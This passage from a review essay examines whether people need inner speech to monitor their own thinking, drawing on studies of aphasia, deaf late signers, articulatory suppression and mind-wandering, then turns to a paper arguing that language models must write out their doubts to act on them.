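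So animals and infants do not need speech to decline a test, give up waiting, ask for a hint or look again. These forms of control are useful, and people rely on them constantly. But in all these experiments, the subjects judged something they had seen, heard, smelled or remembered. None of the experiments tested whether they could tell that a piece of reasoning was bad.

Such an experiment would be hard to design. Suppose a chimpanzee learns that every cup with food in it has a blue lid, and then starts choosing any cup with a blue lid, making the same mistake as the hospital visitor. If it later stops, it may have found some empty cups with blue lids, which wouldn't require it to see that its inference was faulty. To show that it had criticised the inference, it would have to give up its conclusion without learning anything new about the cups, and even then it might only have felt less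 sure.

Similarly, a weak feeling of rightness, which Thompson studied in people, may make the visitor reconsider, but he would still have to work out that he had reversed "all nurses wear blue badges". Bermúdez claims that the visitor needs a sentence for that step, and the experiments with animals and infants do not test that claim.

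## What people with impaired or late-acquired language can monitor

Most people with aphasia lost part of their language in a stroke. Many can still follow instructions, rate how sure they are and sort things into abstract categories, so researchers can ask more of them than of animals or infants. If people need inner speech to monitor themselves, people whose inner speech is damaged by aphasia should misjudge their own performance even on tasks they do well.

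Langland-Hassan and colleagues tested this in 2017 and knew of no earlier quantitative study. They compared nine people with aphasia, who had more trouble producing language than understanding it, with eleven healthy adults of similar age and education. They measured inner speech with a silent rhyming test of 40 pairs of pictures. The healthy adults judged 37.2 pairs correctly on average, while the people with aphasia judged 20.8 correctly, where guessing would give about 20.

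### Sorting pictures and betting on the result

In the main experiment, each trial had three steps:

1. The participant saw five pictures and touched the four that belonged together.
2. She touched a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show how sure she was.
3. She either bet on her choice or declined. If she bet, she saw five new pictures and had to find one that went with her four, winning three tokens if she was right and losing three if she was wrong. Declining earned one token, as in the opt-out tasks used with animals.

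On 15 trials, the four pictures shared a visible feature, such as being large green circles. On another 15, they belonged to the same setting, such as a picnic. On the last 15, they shared only an abstract category. For example, a tree, an elephant, a fish and a bird are living things, but a vase is not.

The people with aphasia found the right four about as often as the healthy adults on all three kinds of trial. They also judged their own choices about as well when the pictures shared a visible feature or a setting, but they did worse with abstract categories. The researchers scored these judgements in two ways:

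confidence score = (right and smiling + wrong and not smiling) / 15

betting score = (right and bet + wrong and declined) / 15

On abstract categories, the aphasia group averaged 0.70 on both scores and the healthy group averaged 0.88. This means the aphasia group's confidence or bet did not match the result on four or five of 15 trials, compared with about two for the healthy group.

Langland-Hassan and colleagues suggest that healthy people silently name a category when they find it, and that they know they have succeeded because they hear "living things" in their heads. On the other trials, a mental image of a green circle or a picnic could do the same. If this is right, inner speech is one cue among several, and lacking it matters only when people have no mental image to use instead. The words also would not need to be about the person's own thinking, since "living things" describes the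 pictures in the task.

### Worse judgement or more caution?

The two scores have a weakness that the researchers do not discuss. They mix up how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones with how confident they are in general. Suppose Dora and Eli each sort 13 trials correctly and two wrongly:

| | Right, smiling | Right, not smiling | Wrong, smiling | Wrong, not smiling | Confidence score |
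|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Eli | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

Dora touches the smiling face every time, so her ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong. Eli was unsure of six answers, and both of his mistakes are among them, so his ratings help identify his mistakes. Yet Dora's score is close to the healthy group's average, and Eli's is close to the aphasia group's.

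The people with aphasia may therefore have been more cautious about abstract categories rather than worse at spotting their mistakes. If they doubted correct answers because no name for the category came to mind, that would mean inner speech affects how sure people feel, but not that they need it to detect errors.

The people with aphasia may also have been cautious because they were slow. When they bet on an abstract category, they took 22.8 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the healthy group. Langland-Hassan and colleagues point out that the aphasia group was slower on every kind of trial but judged itself worse on only one. However, abstract categories slowed the aphasia group by about four seconds relative to the other trials, and the healthy group by only about one. Valerie Thompson found that people tend to trust answers that come quickly, so a slow answer might have felt wrong even when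 it was right.

Strokes can also damage abilities other than language. Seven of the nine people scored in the normal range on all the non-verbal tests of attention, planning and spatial skills, and the scores did not correlate with how well people judged their abstract sorting. But a sample of nine can reveal only a very strong correlation. A comparison group of stroke patients without aphasia would have been a better check.

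### Is silent rhyming a good test of inner speech?

To judge a rhyme silently, people have to find two names, keep both in mind and compare their sounds. They could fail at any of these steps and still be able to talk to themselves.

Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, had studied this problem in 11 people, including the nine who took part in the later experiment. When someone read the words aloud to them, they judged almost nine rhymes out of ten correctly, so they knew what a rhyme was. How well they judged rhymes silently did not correlate with how well they named objects aloud. One woman scored 57 out of 60 on a naming test but judged only 27 of the 40 silent rhymes correctly. Either her inner speech was much worse than her outer speech, or the rhyming test requires more than inner speech.

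*Silent Strategies*, a 2025 dissertation, points towards the second explanation. Scores on silent rhyming correlated with the severity of people's aphasia and with their reasoning and problem-solving, but their own reports of inner speech did not. Many people with aphasia also said they still talked to themselves often. These reports may be inaccurate, but they are a reason not to conclude that the nine people in the 2017 experiment had no inner speech.

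### A larger study with a different result

The closest thing to a replication is *Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language* (Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues, 2021), which tested 20 people with aphasia and 20 healthy adults. On each of 80 trials, participants chose which of four pictures went best with another picture, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In one of the more abstract trials, the correct match for a piece of leather was milk, rather than orange juice, cola or wine, because leather and milk both come from cows.

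The aphasia group and the healthy group gave similar confidence ratings at every level of abstractness, although the aphasia group chose correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 82% for the healthy group. The researchers had expected the aphasia group to lose confidence more than the healthy group as the trials became more abstract.

The people with aphasia took about a second longer to rate their confidence, and those with the worst speech and naming took longest. But slow ratings were correlated just as strongly with poor memory scores, and were also correlated with age. The researchers tested dozens of correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

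This study compared how confident the groups were, not how well their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding. The aphasia group made more mistakes than the healthy group but was about as sure of its answers, so if anything it seems to have been too confident. That does not fit easily with the idea that people with aphasia doubt themselves because they lack a word.

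### Inner speech and executive function

To act on what they monitor, people need executive function, the set of abilities they use to direct their behaviour towards a goal. Fama, McCall and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from aphasia suggests a bidirectional relationship*, gave 59 adults with aphasia two kinds of inner speech test and measured five aspects of executive function, including switching between tasks and dealing with conflicting responses. People with better inner speech tended to do better on every aspect except holding back a response, though the researchers call the links tentative.

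Many participants had poor inner speech but intact executive function, and others had the reverse. This is good evidence that neither strictly depends on the other. Fama and colleagues suggest that people use inner speech to remind themselves what to do, and that executive function helps them with complicated tests of inner speech. Someone might therefore fail a silent rhyming test because of poor executive function, which is another reason to interpret the test carefully.

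### Reacting to mistakes without recognising the problem

Some people with aphasia don't realise how impaired their language is. In *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, Dean, Della Sala and colleagues investigated whether such people still notice individual mistakes. They asked 48 people with aphasia to name 40 drawings and never told them whether they were right. When someone's first answer was wrong, the researchers looked for any sign that the person tried to correct it, such as another try, a description of the object, a comment or a pause followed by more speech.

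The participants also rated their everyday difficulties with language by pointing to a scale, and relatives or professional carers rated the same difficulties. The researchers classed eleven participants as unaware because they rated their difficulties as much milder than their relatives or carers did. The unaware participants still reacted to 38% of their naming errors, compared with 60% for the aware participants. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the unaware group was small.

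Someone can therefore catch particular mistakes without accepting that she often makes them. The questionnaire was about daily life, not the drawings, so she might still admit a mistake she had just tried to correct. The result suggests that asking people about their abilities is a poor way to find out what they notice during a task.

The two measures also depended on different abilities. People who understood words better reacted to more of their errors, whereas those who corrected themselves successfully more often had a more accurate view of their difficulties. Dean and colleagues think the first result supports the theory that people detect slips by listening to their own speech, either aloud or in their heads before they speak. According to a rival theory, the brain detects a slip when two words compete during production, without relying on comprehension. Nozari and colleagues found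 support for that theory in a study of aphasia, where error detection did not correlate with comprehension.

Language helps people catch mistakes in their own words, as either theory would lead us to expect, but they might catch mistakes in arithmetic or memory in some other way. There is also little evidence that a lack of inner speech makes people unaware of their aphasia. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* found no strong relationship between inner speech and awareness of aphasia, but only two of its participants lacked awareness.

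### Reasoning with almost no grammar

The people in the betting experiment had kept much of their language. Rosemary Varley and others have studied people who had lost far more. Some of them could still calculate, reason about causes and work out what others believed. In a 2024 review, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought.

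The best recent evidence comes from two men with severe aphasia, whom Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) call S.A. and G.S. in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Both did badly on grammar tests and could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But they did well at finding the hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and applying it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. 39 out of 40, similar to healthy people their age. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they got 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

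Neither man is likely to have done this by talking to himself in sentences. Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults while they judged whether conclusions followed from premises. The brain's language areas were no more active for harder arguments than for easier ones. But the arguments were written in sentences, so this result does not rule out Bermúdez's claim that people need sentences to reflect on how their thoughts are connected.

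The number task also shows more about reasoning than about self-monitoring. The men learned after each answer whether it was right, so they had to revise their guesses but did not have to notice for themselves that a guess was bad. G.S. gave better evidence of self-monitoring when he drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found, including one for reversing a list. He could evidently express his own hypothesis without a sentence, in a form that he and others could examine. If he had also bet on each answer before learning whether it was right, the experiment would have shown how well he could judge his own reasoning.

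Group studies give less favourable results. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that people with poor comprehension also did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and must use feedback on their errors to work out the new one. Some patients kept using the old rule, and those who were worse at repeating words did so more often. Failing to switch rules is a failure of control, and the researchers think inner speech may normally help people monitor and prompt themselves.

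Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking, so one stroke often damages both. This is a strong reply to the claim that language is necessary, because one person who reasons well without it is a counterexample, however many others do badly. It is weaker against the claim that language helps, since two men can't show how much language helps people in general to reason.

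### Why aphasia cannot settle the question about childhood

Everyone in these studies learned to speak as a child, so they may have kept anything they learned from conversation about checking their own thinking, even after losing language. Kean and colleagues say their results have no bearing on whether children need language to learn to reason.

Deaf people who acquired language late provide further evidence. Deaf children with hearing parents often see little or no sign language early on and struggle to learn a spoken language, so their language may be delayed by several years. Researchers have mostly tested whether these children understand false beliefs. In a typical test, a character puts an object somewhere, someone moves it without the character seeing, and the child has to say where the character will look for it.

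Hearing children usually pass false belief tests at about four. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes two studies in which deaf children with delayed language passed later. The tests used as few words as possible, so the children's difficulty was not just in following the instructions. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies and understood sentences that contain one statement inside another, such as "she thinks that the ball is in the box".

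Adults who never learned a conventional language are a more extreme case. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with gestures of their own, known as homesign. A lifetime of watching other people interact had not been enough to teach them to understand false beliefs.

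Other findings fit less well with the idea that late language is the cause. *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* describes a study in which 94 deaf university students did worse than hearing students at recognising sarcasm and solving harder false-belief problems, although their language was good enough for university. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, discusses results from deaf young adults on the same kinds of problem. Those who had learned to sign earlier did no better, and neither did the few who had signed from birth.

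If late language explained the difficulty, people who had signed from birth should have had an advantage. But there were few of them, and according to the review, the test was probably in writing, which would have made it partly a test of reading. The analysis also included people who had failed questions checking whether they understood the stories.

Children who acquire language late have also missed much of the conversation around them, and cochlear implants, devices that provide a sense of hearing, do not quickly make up for this. *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* reports that deaf children who had received implants by the age of 20 months still scored below hearing children, though the scores came from parent questionnaires rather than tests.

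It is also possible that language helps children answer questions about beliefs more than it helps them understand beliefs. *False belief understanding in deaf children* cites experiments in which hearing infants aged 6 to 24 months looked at a scene as if they expected someone to act on a false belief. Researchers disagree about what such looks mean.

All of these tests measure understanding of other people's minds. On Carruthers's theory, one system interprets both oneself and others, so people who have trouble understanding others' false beliefs should also have trouble knowing their own beliefs. They could still notice when they were unsure, since 20-month-old infants ask for help when they have forgotten where something is hidden, more than two years before they can pass a standard false-belief test.

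Researchers could test this by giving homesigners and people who have signed from birth a memory test in which they may decline hard questions, then comparing the two groups' choices. Such a test can be taught without words, since even monkeys can learn one.

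## What happens when inner speech is blocked, absent or encouraged in healthy adults

Strokes rarely damage inner speech alone, so it is hard to tell how much of a patient's difficulty comes from a lack of words. Researchers can avoid this problem by interfering with healthy adults' inner speech for a few minutes. They can also study people who say they rarely use inner speech, or ask people to put more of their thinking into words than usual.

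These experiments test whether people use words while monitoring or controlling their thinking. Like the studies of aphasia, they can't show whether people needed language to acquire these abilities.

### Blocking inner speech with repeated syllables

In articulatory suppression, people repeat something irrelevant, such as "the, the, the", while they do another task. This keeps the brain's system for planning speech busy, so they can't easily use it to rehearse a phone number or remind themselves what to do next. If they do the other task worse than usual, inner speech may have been helping them.

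But talking can itself be distracting. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* points out that a phone conversation, even hands-free, can impair driving as badly as alcohol does, which doesn't show that people need inner speech to drive. Researchers therefore compare suppression with a control task that needs no language, often tapping a foot to the same beat. Suppression counts as evidence about inner speech only if it impairs performance more than the control task does.

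Suppose someone works through lists of sums. Some lists contain only additions or only subtractions, while in others she has to add and subtract in turn. Psychologists call the extra time that alternating takes the switch cost. With invented times in seconds, her results might look like this:

| Second task | List with one operation | Alternating list | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 72 | 12 |
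| Tapping a foot | 66 | 79 | 13 |
| Repeating a syllable | 66 | 94 | 28 |

Tapping and repeating a syllable slow her down equally on the simple lists, which suggests that they are equally distracting. But her switch cost is 15 seconds higher when she repeats the syllable than when she taps, and researchers would attribute that difference to the loss of inner speech.

This reasoning fails if the verbal task is harder than the non-verbal one. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment in which a verbal task made people worse at a false-belief problem and a non-verbal task did not, which suggested that adults need language to work out what others believe. When Dungan and Saxe matched the two tasks better for difficulty, both made people worse by a similar amount.

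There is also no standard way to carry out suppression. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, reviewed 147 studies in which people repeated syllables, words or numbers, such as "la", "California" or "753". Participants spoke aloud, whispered or only moved their lips, and they either followed a beat or chose their own pace. Remembering a three-digit number takes more effort than remembering one syllable, and a real word may bring its meaning to mind. If participants repeat something silently, the experimenter can't check that they are doing it. De Livio and colleagues found little research on how much these choices matter.

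Negative results are therefore hard to interpret. If suppression has no effect on a task, people may not need inner speech for it, or they may have fitted a few words in between the syllables. Condensed inner speech might also continue despite the interference.

### Switching tasks and losing track of the rule

Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, found a pattern like the one in the table. Repeating "a-b-c" greatly increased the extra time people needed to alternate between addition and subtraction when they had to keep track of which operation came next, but had little effect when a plus or minus sign showed the operation.

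People therefore seem to use words such as "now subtract" to remind themselves what to do, a simpler version of the self-cueing that Frankish describes. This is a kind of control, but suppression may do harm without affecting monitoring. The sign shows people which operation to use, not how well they are doing. If they had done badly because they could no longer monitor themselves, the sign should not have helped so much. They probably did badly because they forgot which operation they had just used.

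Two further studies suggest that words mainly help people remember the current task. The switch cost in the table combines two slowdowns. People are slower when they have two tasks to do, even on problems where the task stays the same, and slower still when they change from one task to the other. Laurent, Millot and colleagues (2016), in *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching*, recorded electrical activity from muscles at the larynx to measure inner speech without blocking it. People used inner speech more when they had to cue themselves, and its use was more closely related to the slowdown from having two tasks than to the slowdown from changing between them.

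*The phonological loop in task alternation and task repetition* tested the same idea with suppression. People are normally faster when they do the same task twice in a row, perhaps because its rule is still active in their memory. Repeating syllables reduced this advantage, which is consistent with people using words to keep the rule active.

Suppression also makes people keep following rules that no longer apply. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* (Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans, 2012) describes an experiment by Dunbar and Sussman that used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. After the rule first changed, healthy people who were repeating words kept using the old rule more often, while people who were listening for tones did not. The test gives feedback, so participants didn't have to detect their own errors. Those repeating words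 had trouble using the feedback, and Gaillard and colleagues think this was because participants lost track of the rules.

In another experiment that they describe, Tullett and Inzlicht asked people to press a button for some signals and hold back for others. People wrongly pressed the button more often while repeating the word "computer" than while drawing circles with their weaker hand.

Gaillard and colleagues asked whether people can lose control of something while remaining conscious of it. They compared this to the game in which players must answer questions without saying "yes" or "no". A player who blurts out "yes" usually realises her mistake immediately, so her monitoring works even though her control has failed.

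In their experiment, 57 students pressed keys to follow a dot that moved between four positions, without knowing that its path followed a repeating sequence. The researchers then told the students there was a pattern and asked them first to reproduce it and later to avoid it. When trying to avoid it, students who were repeating "ba" still produced about 40 of a possible 96 three-step fragments of the pattern, while those who were tapping or had no second task produced about 32. In a final test, all the groups recognised fragments of the pattern about equally well.

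This looks like a loss of control without a loss of awareness, but the evidence is weak. The effect of suppression on avoiding the pattern was not statistically significantly larger than its effect on reproducing it. The students had also stopped repeating "ba" by the time of the recognition test, so they could use inner speech again.

Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022) reviewed 101 studies that used suppression or similar verbal tasks in *Verbal interference paradigms*. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things with obvious names, remind themselves what to do, and keep track of intermediate results in arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people understand other minds or do reasoning that depends on visual detail.

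A review of studies that blocked inner speech covered memory, arithmetic, reasoning and task switching, among other things, but confidence judgements were not one of the main kinds of task. Most of the research on blocking inner speech has measured how well people perform a task rather than how well they judge their own performance.

Suppression could still impair monitoring indirectly, by making people lose words from memory. If the woman who multiplied 17 by 24 forgot 340 while repeating "the, the, the", she might accept 308 because she had nothing to compare it with. With 340 written in front of her, she might notice the mistake even while repeating the word.

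### Noticing that one's mind has wandered

A person can read half a page before realising that she has been thinking about dinner. She was conscious of those thoughts but had not noticed that they had replaced her reading. Realising this is a form of monitoring, and because she does it unprompted, it is a good test of whether inner speech helps people monitor their thinking.

Bastian, Lerique and colleagues (2017), in *Language facilitates introspection*, gave 29 students a monotonous task. A digit appeared every two seconds, and they had to press a key for every digit except 3. They also had to press a different key whenever they noticed their mind had wandered. In some blocks they did nothing else, while in others they tapped a foot or repeated "a-b-c" aloud. Four times in each block, the computer interrupted them with questions about whether they had been thinking about the task and how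 aware they had been of their thoughts.

The interruptions measured how much the students' minds wandered, and the key presses measured how often they noticed this for themselves. Four students did not follow the instructions, which left 25:

| | No second task | Tapping | Repeating "a-b-c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes noticed without prompting (average) | 3.04 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| Mind wandering when interrupted | 37.6% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
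| Aware of it, if mind wandering | 61.8% | 58.9% | 53.6% |

The students noticed about a third fewer episodes of mind wandering while repeating "a-b-c". The other two measures did not differ significantly between conditions. Bastian and colleagues conclude that inner speech helps people notice that their minds have wandered.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the students' minds wandered slightly less while they repeated "a-b-c", which left fewer episodes to notice. Dividing the number of episodes noticed by how often students were off task when interrupted gives 5.8 for "a-b-c", 7.6 for tapping and 8.1 for no second task. With this rough correction, repeating "a-b-c" reduced noticing by about a quarter.

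The students may also have noticed lapses but forgotten to report them, since they might normally have reminded themselves in words. When the computer interrupted them, they did not need to remember to report. They still reported the least awareness during suppression, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But they wrongly pressed the key for a 3 about as often during suppression as with no second task, so they had not forgotten the instructions altogether.

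A second experiment avoided the problem of forgetting by having the computer interrupt people to ask about mind-wandering. Bastian and colleagues tried to encourage inner speech rather than block it, by showing 24 people a mixture of words and pictures, such as the word "dog" or a picture of one. Reading often involves inner speech, so they expected people to be more aware of mind-wandering when there were more words. When 33%, 50% and 67% of the items were words, people were aware of 36.0%, 39.7% and 46.7% of the episodes caught by the interruptions. Nobody noticed the proportion of words changing, so people could not have been trying to give the expected answers.

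However, people did not report more inner speech in the blocks with more words, and the mind-wandering episodes they were aware of were no more verbal than the others. The words made people more aware of their wandering thoughts, but it is unclear whether inner speech was the reason.

Bastian and colleagues also used a phone app to ask 69 people about their thoughts at random moments. People reported more vivid inner speech when they were aware that their minds had wandered (an average of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 3) than when they were unaware (1.04). The vividness of images and sounds did not predict awareness. But thoughts in words may be easier to remember, which could make people feel afterwards that they had been aware of their minds wandering.

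If inner speech does help people notice that their minds have wandered, it could do so in two ways. A wandering thought may be easier to notice when it is in words, such as a silent rehearsal of what to tell one's sister. Or people may use words to notice it, by telling themselves something like "I'm drifting off". If only the first is true, people might notice the thought without using words, which would fit Carruthers's theory that people use inner speech as evidence of what they are thinking.

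In the first experiment, students reported inner speech in 36% of the episodes they noticed themselves and 18% of those the computer caught, which suggests that verbal thoughts are easier to notice. But most of the episodes they noticed involved no reported inner speech, and they still noticed about two on average while repeating "a-b-c". Words therefore seem to make noticing more likely without being necessary for it.

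Knowing what one is attending to is also different from knowing whether an answer is right. Bastian and colleagues suggest testing next whether inner speech affects confidence and the feeling of knowing.

### People who report little inner speech

Some people say they hardly ever talk to themselves. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, called a lack of inner speech "anendophasia" and tested whether it affects what people can do. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, they recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether people think about problems by having a conversation with themselves.

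Participants memorised lists of five words, judged whether the names of two pictures rhymed, and alternated between adding and subtracting 3. In a fourth task, they decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Related to inner speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in order, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door" | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes |
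| Alternating sums without a cue: accuracy | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Alternating sums without a cue: time per sum | 2.68 s | 2.71 s | No |

The last column is based on statistical tests of each whole task, including its easier versions. Inner speech was also unrelated to how people compared the silhouettes.

The results on memory and rhyming suggest that the questionnaire measures a real difference between people. They also give some support to using silent rhyming as a test of inner speech in people with aphasia, although the healthy people with little inner speech judged most of the rhymes correctly. All four non-native English speakers were in the group with less inner speech, which may complicate the interpretation of these results.

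Suppression makes people worse at switching between types of sum without a cue, but surprisingly, people who report little inner speech do this about as well as anyone else. Nedergaard and Lupyan think these people may have found other ways to keep track. Someone who has never relied on inner speech has had years to find an alternative, such as picturing a plus sign or moving a finger, whereas participants in a suppression experiment suddenly lose their usual method.

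Some people with little inner speech also seem to compensate by talking aloud. About a quarter of participants said they talked aloud while memorising the words, and among them, those with little inner speech remembered about as many words as those with a lot. Among people who named the pictures aloud in the rhyming task, the two groups also performed about equally well. But participants chose whether to talk, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

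If people with little inner speech do use other methods, that is good evidence that not everyone needs inner speech to direct their own behaviour. However, the study was only large enough to detect medium or large differences, so it could have missed a small disadvantage in switching. Both groups also got over 90% of the sums right, which left little room for a difference in accuracy.

Alternatively, people who report little inner speech may talk to themselves without noticing. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that the questionnaire can't distinguish a lack of inner speech from a lack of awareness of it. Many people in the group with less inner speech also reported some, so few of them may have had none.

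Suppressing inner speech by having people repeat a syllable could help to settle this. If people who report little inner speech have found other ways to remind themselves, the repetition should hardly affect how well they switch between tasks. If it impairs their switching as much as other people's, they have probably been using inner speech without knowing it.

None of the four tasks measured how well people judged their own performance. Researchers could test more directly whether monitoring needs words by having people with little inner speech and people with more rate their confidence in each answer, then comparing how well each group separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They would have to account for the differences in memory, since someone who remembers fewer words has less evidence for judging her answers.

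### Thinking aloud and explaining

*Thoughts Beyond Words*, a 1993 study by Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks, suggests that asking people to use more words can make it harder for them to monitor and redirect their thinking. The study used insight problems, in which people tend to get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. For example, ten coins form a triangle that points up, and the solver has to make it point down by moving only three of them. The answer is to move the three corner coins.

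Thinking aloud made people less likely to solve insight problems but did not harm their performance on problems they could solve step by step. In another experiment, people who were interrupted to describe how they were approaching a problem later solved fewer problems than people who spent the interruption on a crossword.

Schooler and colleagues think talking draws attention to thoughts that people can put into words and away from other processes that lead to insight. Describing an approach might also make people more committed to it. Either way, the finding counts against the idea that words generally help people change their approach, because verbal self-monitoring ought to be most useful in insight problems, where people have to give up an approach that isn't working.

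Thinking aloud does not generally cause this harm. Mark Fox, K. Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. When people said whatever they were thinking, the average effect on performance was close to zero (a correlation of −0.03). When they had to describe or explain what they were doing, they performed better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

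Someone who already talks herself through a problem silently may gain nothing from doing it aloud, so the lack of an effect from thinking aloud doesn't show that words are useless. Explaining an answer is different because she has to give a reason for it, which she might not otherwise have thought about, and she may find that she doesn't have one. Being asked for a reason may matter more than putting it into words.

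Research on learning supports the idea that explaining is useful. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, 14 pupils read a text about the heart and circulation and explained each line to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved their scores by 32 percentage points from a test before reading to one afterwards, compared with 22 for the others.

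Explaining could help in several ways, though. It might show a pupil that she doesn't understand a line, which would improve her monitoring. It might also make her connect the line with what she already knows, which would improve her learning even if she never noticed a gap. In an earlier study of students learning from worked physics examples, Chi and colleagues found that the more successful students explained more and judged more accurately what they understood. But the study had only eight students, and noticing more gaps may have led some of them to explain more.

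Comparing pupils who explain each line with pupils who get extra time to rate their understanding of it, without giving reasons, would show whether explaining improves monitoring. If both groups predicted equally well which test questions they would get wrong, explaining probably helps mainly by improving what pupils learn.

### Rating confidence and placing bets

People can show how sure they are by rating their confidence or, as monkeys do, by placing a bet. If putting confidence into words distorts it, bets should separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings do. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in an online experiment, with 204 people in the final analysis.

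On each trial, participants heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, another sequence. They had to decide whether the two were the same. Before the second sequence, one group rated their confidence that they remembered the first. The other group chose between a safe bet, which won one point for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, and a risky bet, which won two points or lost one.

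The two groups answered equally accurately, but the bets reflected accuracy better than the confidence ratings did, even after the researchers corrected for how well people did the task. Nagamura and colleagues suggest that rating confidence may involve extra steps, such as putting a belief into words, and that each step can introduce errors. They also suggest that the prospect of losing points made people judge more carefully.

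The experiment does not support the first explanation over the second. Both groups did the same task and differed mainly in their instructions, so the experiment did not compare speaking with silence. After answering, everyone also rated their confidence on the same five-point scale, and the betting group's ratings were more informative on that scale too. If bets were better only because they avoid words, this advantage should have disappeared when both groups gave ratings.

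The bets are also harder to interpret than they look. If p is the chance of being right, the average number of points from each bet is:

safe = p

risky = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The risky bet is better whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and guessing gives people an even chance. Participants were right about 70% of the time on the easier trials and 60% on the harder ones. Someone who always chose the risky bet, without monitoring her memory at all, would therefore average 1.1 points on the easier trials, compared with 0.7 for always playing safe. The researchers told participants not to stick to one option, so participants' choices reflected this instruction as well as the points.

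Differences in rewards have caused problems in this kind of research before. In Carpenter's study, feedback seemed to make people better at judging their own answers. According to Nagamura and colleagues, Rouy and colleagues (2022) suspected that inconsistent incentives and rating scales had affected the study, and found no genuine improvement when they repeated it under more controlled conditions. This weakens the evidence that feedback can teach people to monitor themselves better.

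A better test of whether words distort confidence would have one group say how sure they were and the other bet without speaking. Both groups would earn the same points for accurate judgements, with the points set so that the safe bet is the better choice for anyone who is guessing. If the bets were still more accurate, the extra step of finding words would be a more likely explanation.

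## The view that a language model must write down its doubts to act on them

Researchers can add or delete a single expression of doubt in a language model's writing and see what changes, which they cannot do with a person's thoughts. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that written doubts matter because a model has no other way to act on its uncertainty. This resembles the strongest claim about people, that they need words at the moment they monitor themselves. But Kim and colleagues accept that a model may assess its own work without words, and argue only that it cannot use the assessment before writing it down.

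### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A language model chooses each token on the basis of the question and the text it has written so far.
2. While it works, its activations may reflect how reliable its reasoning is.
3. This assessment is not part of the text, so it can't influence what the model writes later. Kim and colleagues call it "informationally inert".
4. If the model writes "Wait, is that correct?", the doubt becomes part of the text, and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it.

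Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 has written "340 + 68 = 308". Its activations may carry a signal that something is wrong, but Kim and colleagues think that signal is lost if the model goes on to write "so the answer is 308". They believe this is why models often carry on after a mistake that never produces an obvious contradiction. In one of their examples, a model trying to find the smallest sphere that would hold certain boxes was still rewriting the same equation at step 245.

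### What the entropy inequality shows

Kim and colleagues express the benefit of writing down a doubt in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when the model is certain of one answer and 1 when two answers are equally likely. Let Y be the answer, s the question and text so far, and v the written doubt. Their inequality is:

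H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s)

In words, uncertainty about the answer is no greater after the doubt than before it. This is a standard result in information theory, but it holds only on average, over everything the model might have written at that point. Suppose the model that wrote 308 will continue with either "so" or "wait" (the numbers are invented):

| | How often | Probability of 308 | Probability of 408 | Entropy |
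|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the next word | | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| After "so" | 75% | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| After "wait" | 25% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The average entropy after the next word is 0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 1.00, or about 0.60, which is lower than 0.72. But when the model writes "wait", its entropy goes up. A useful doubt should raise entropy here, because the model was too sure of a wrong answer.

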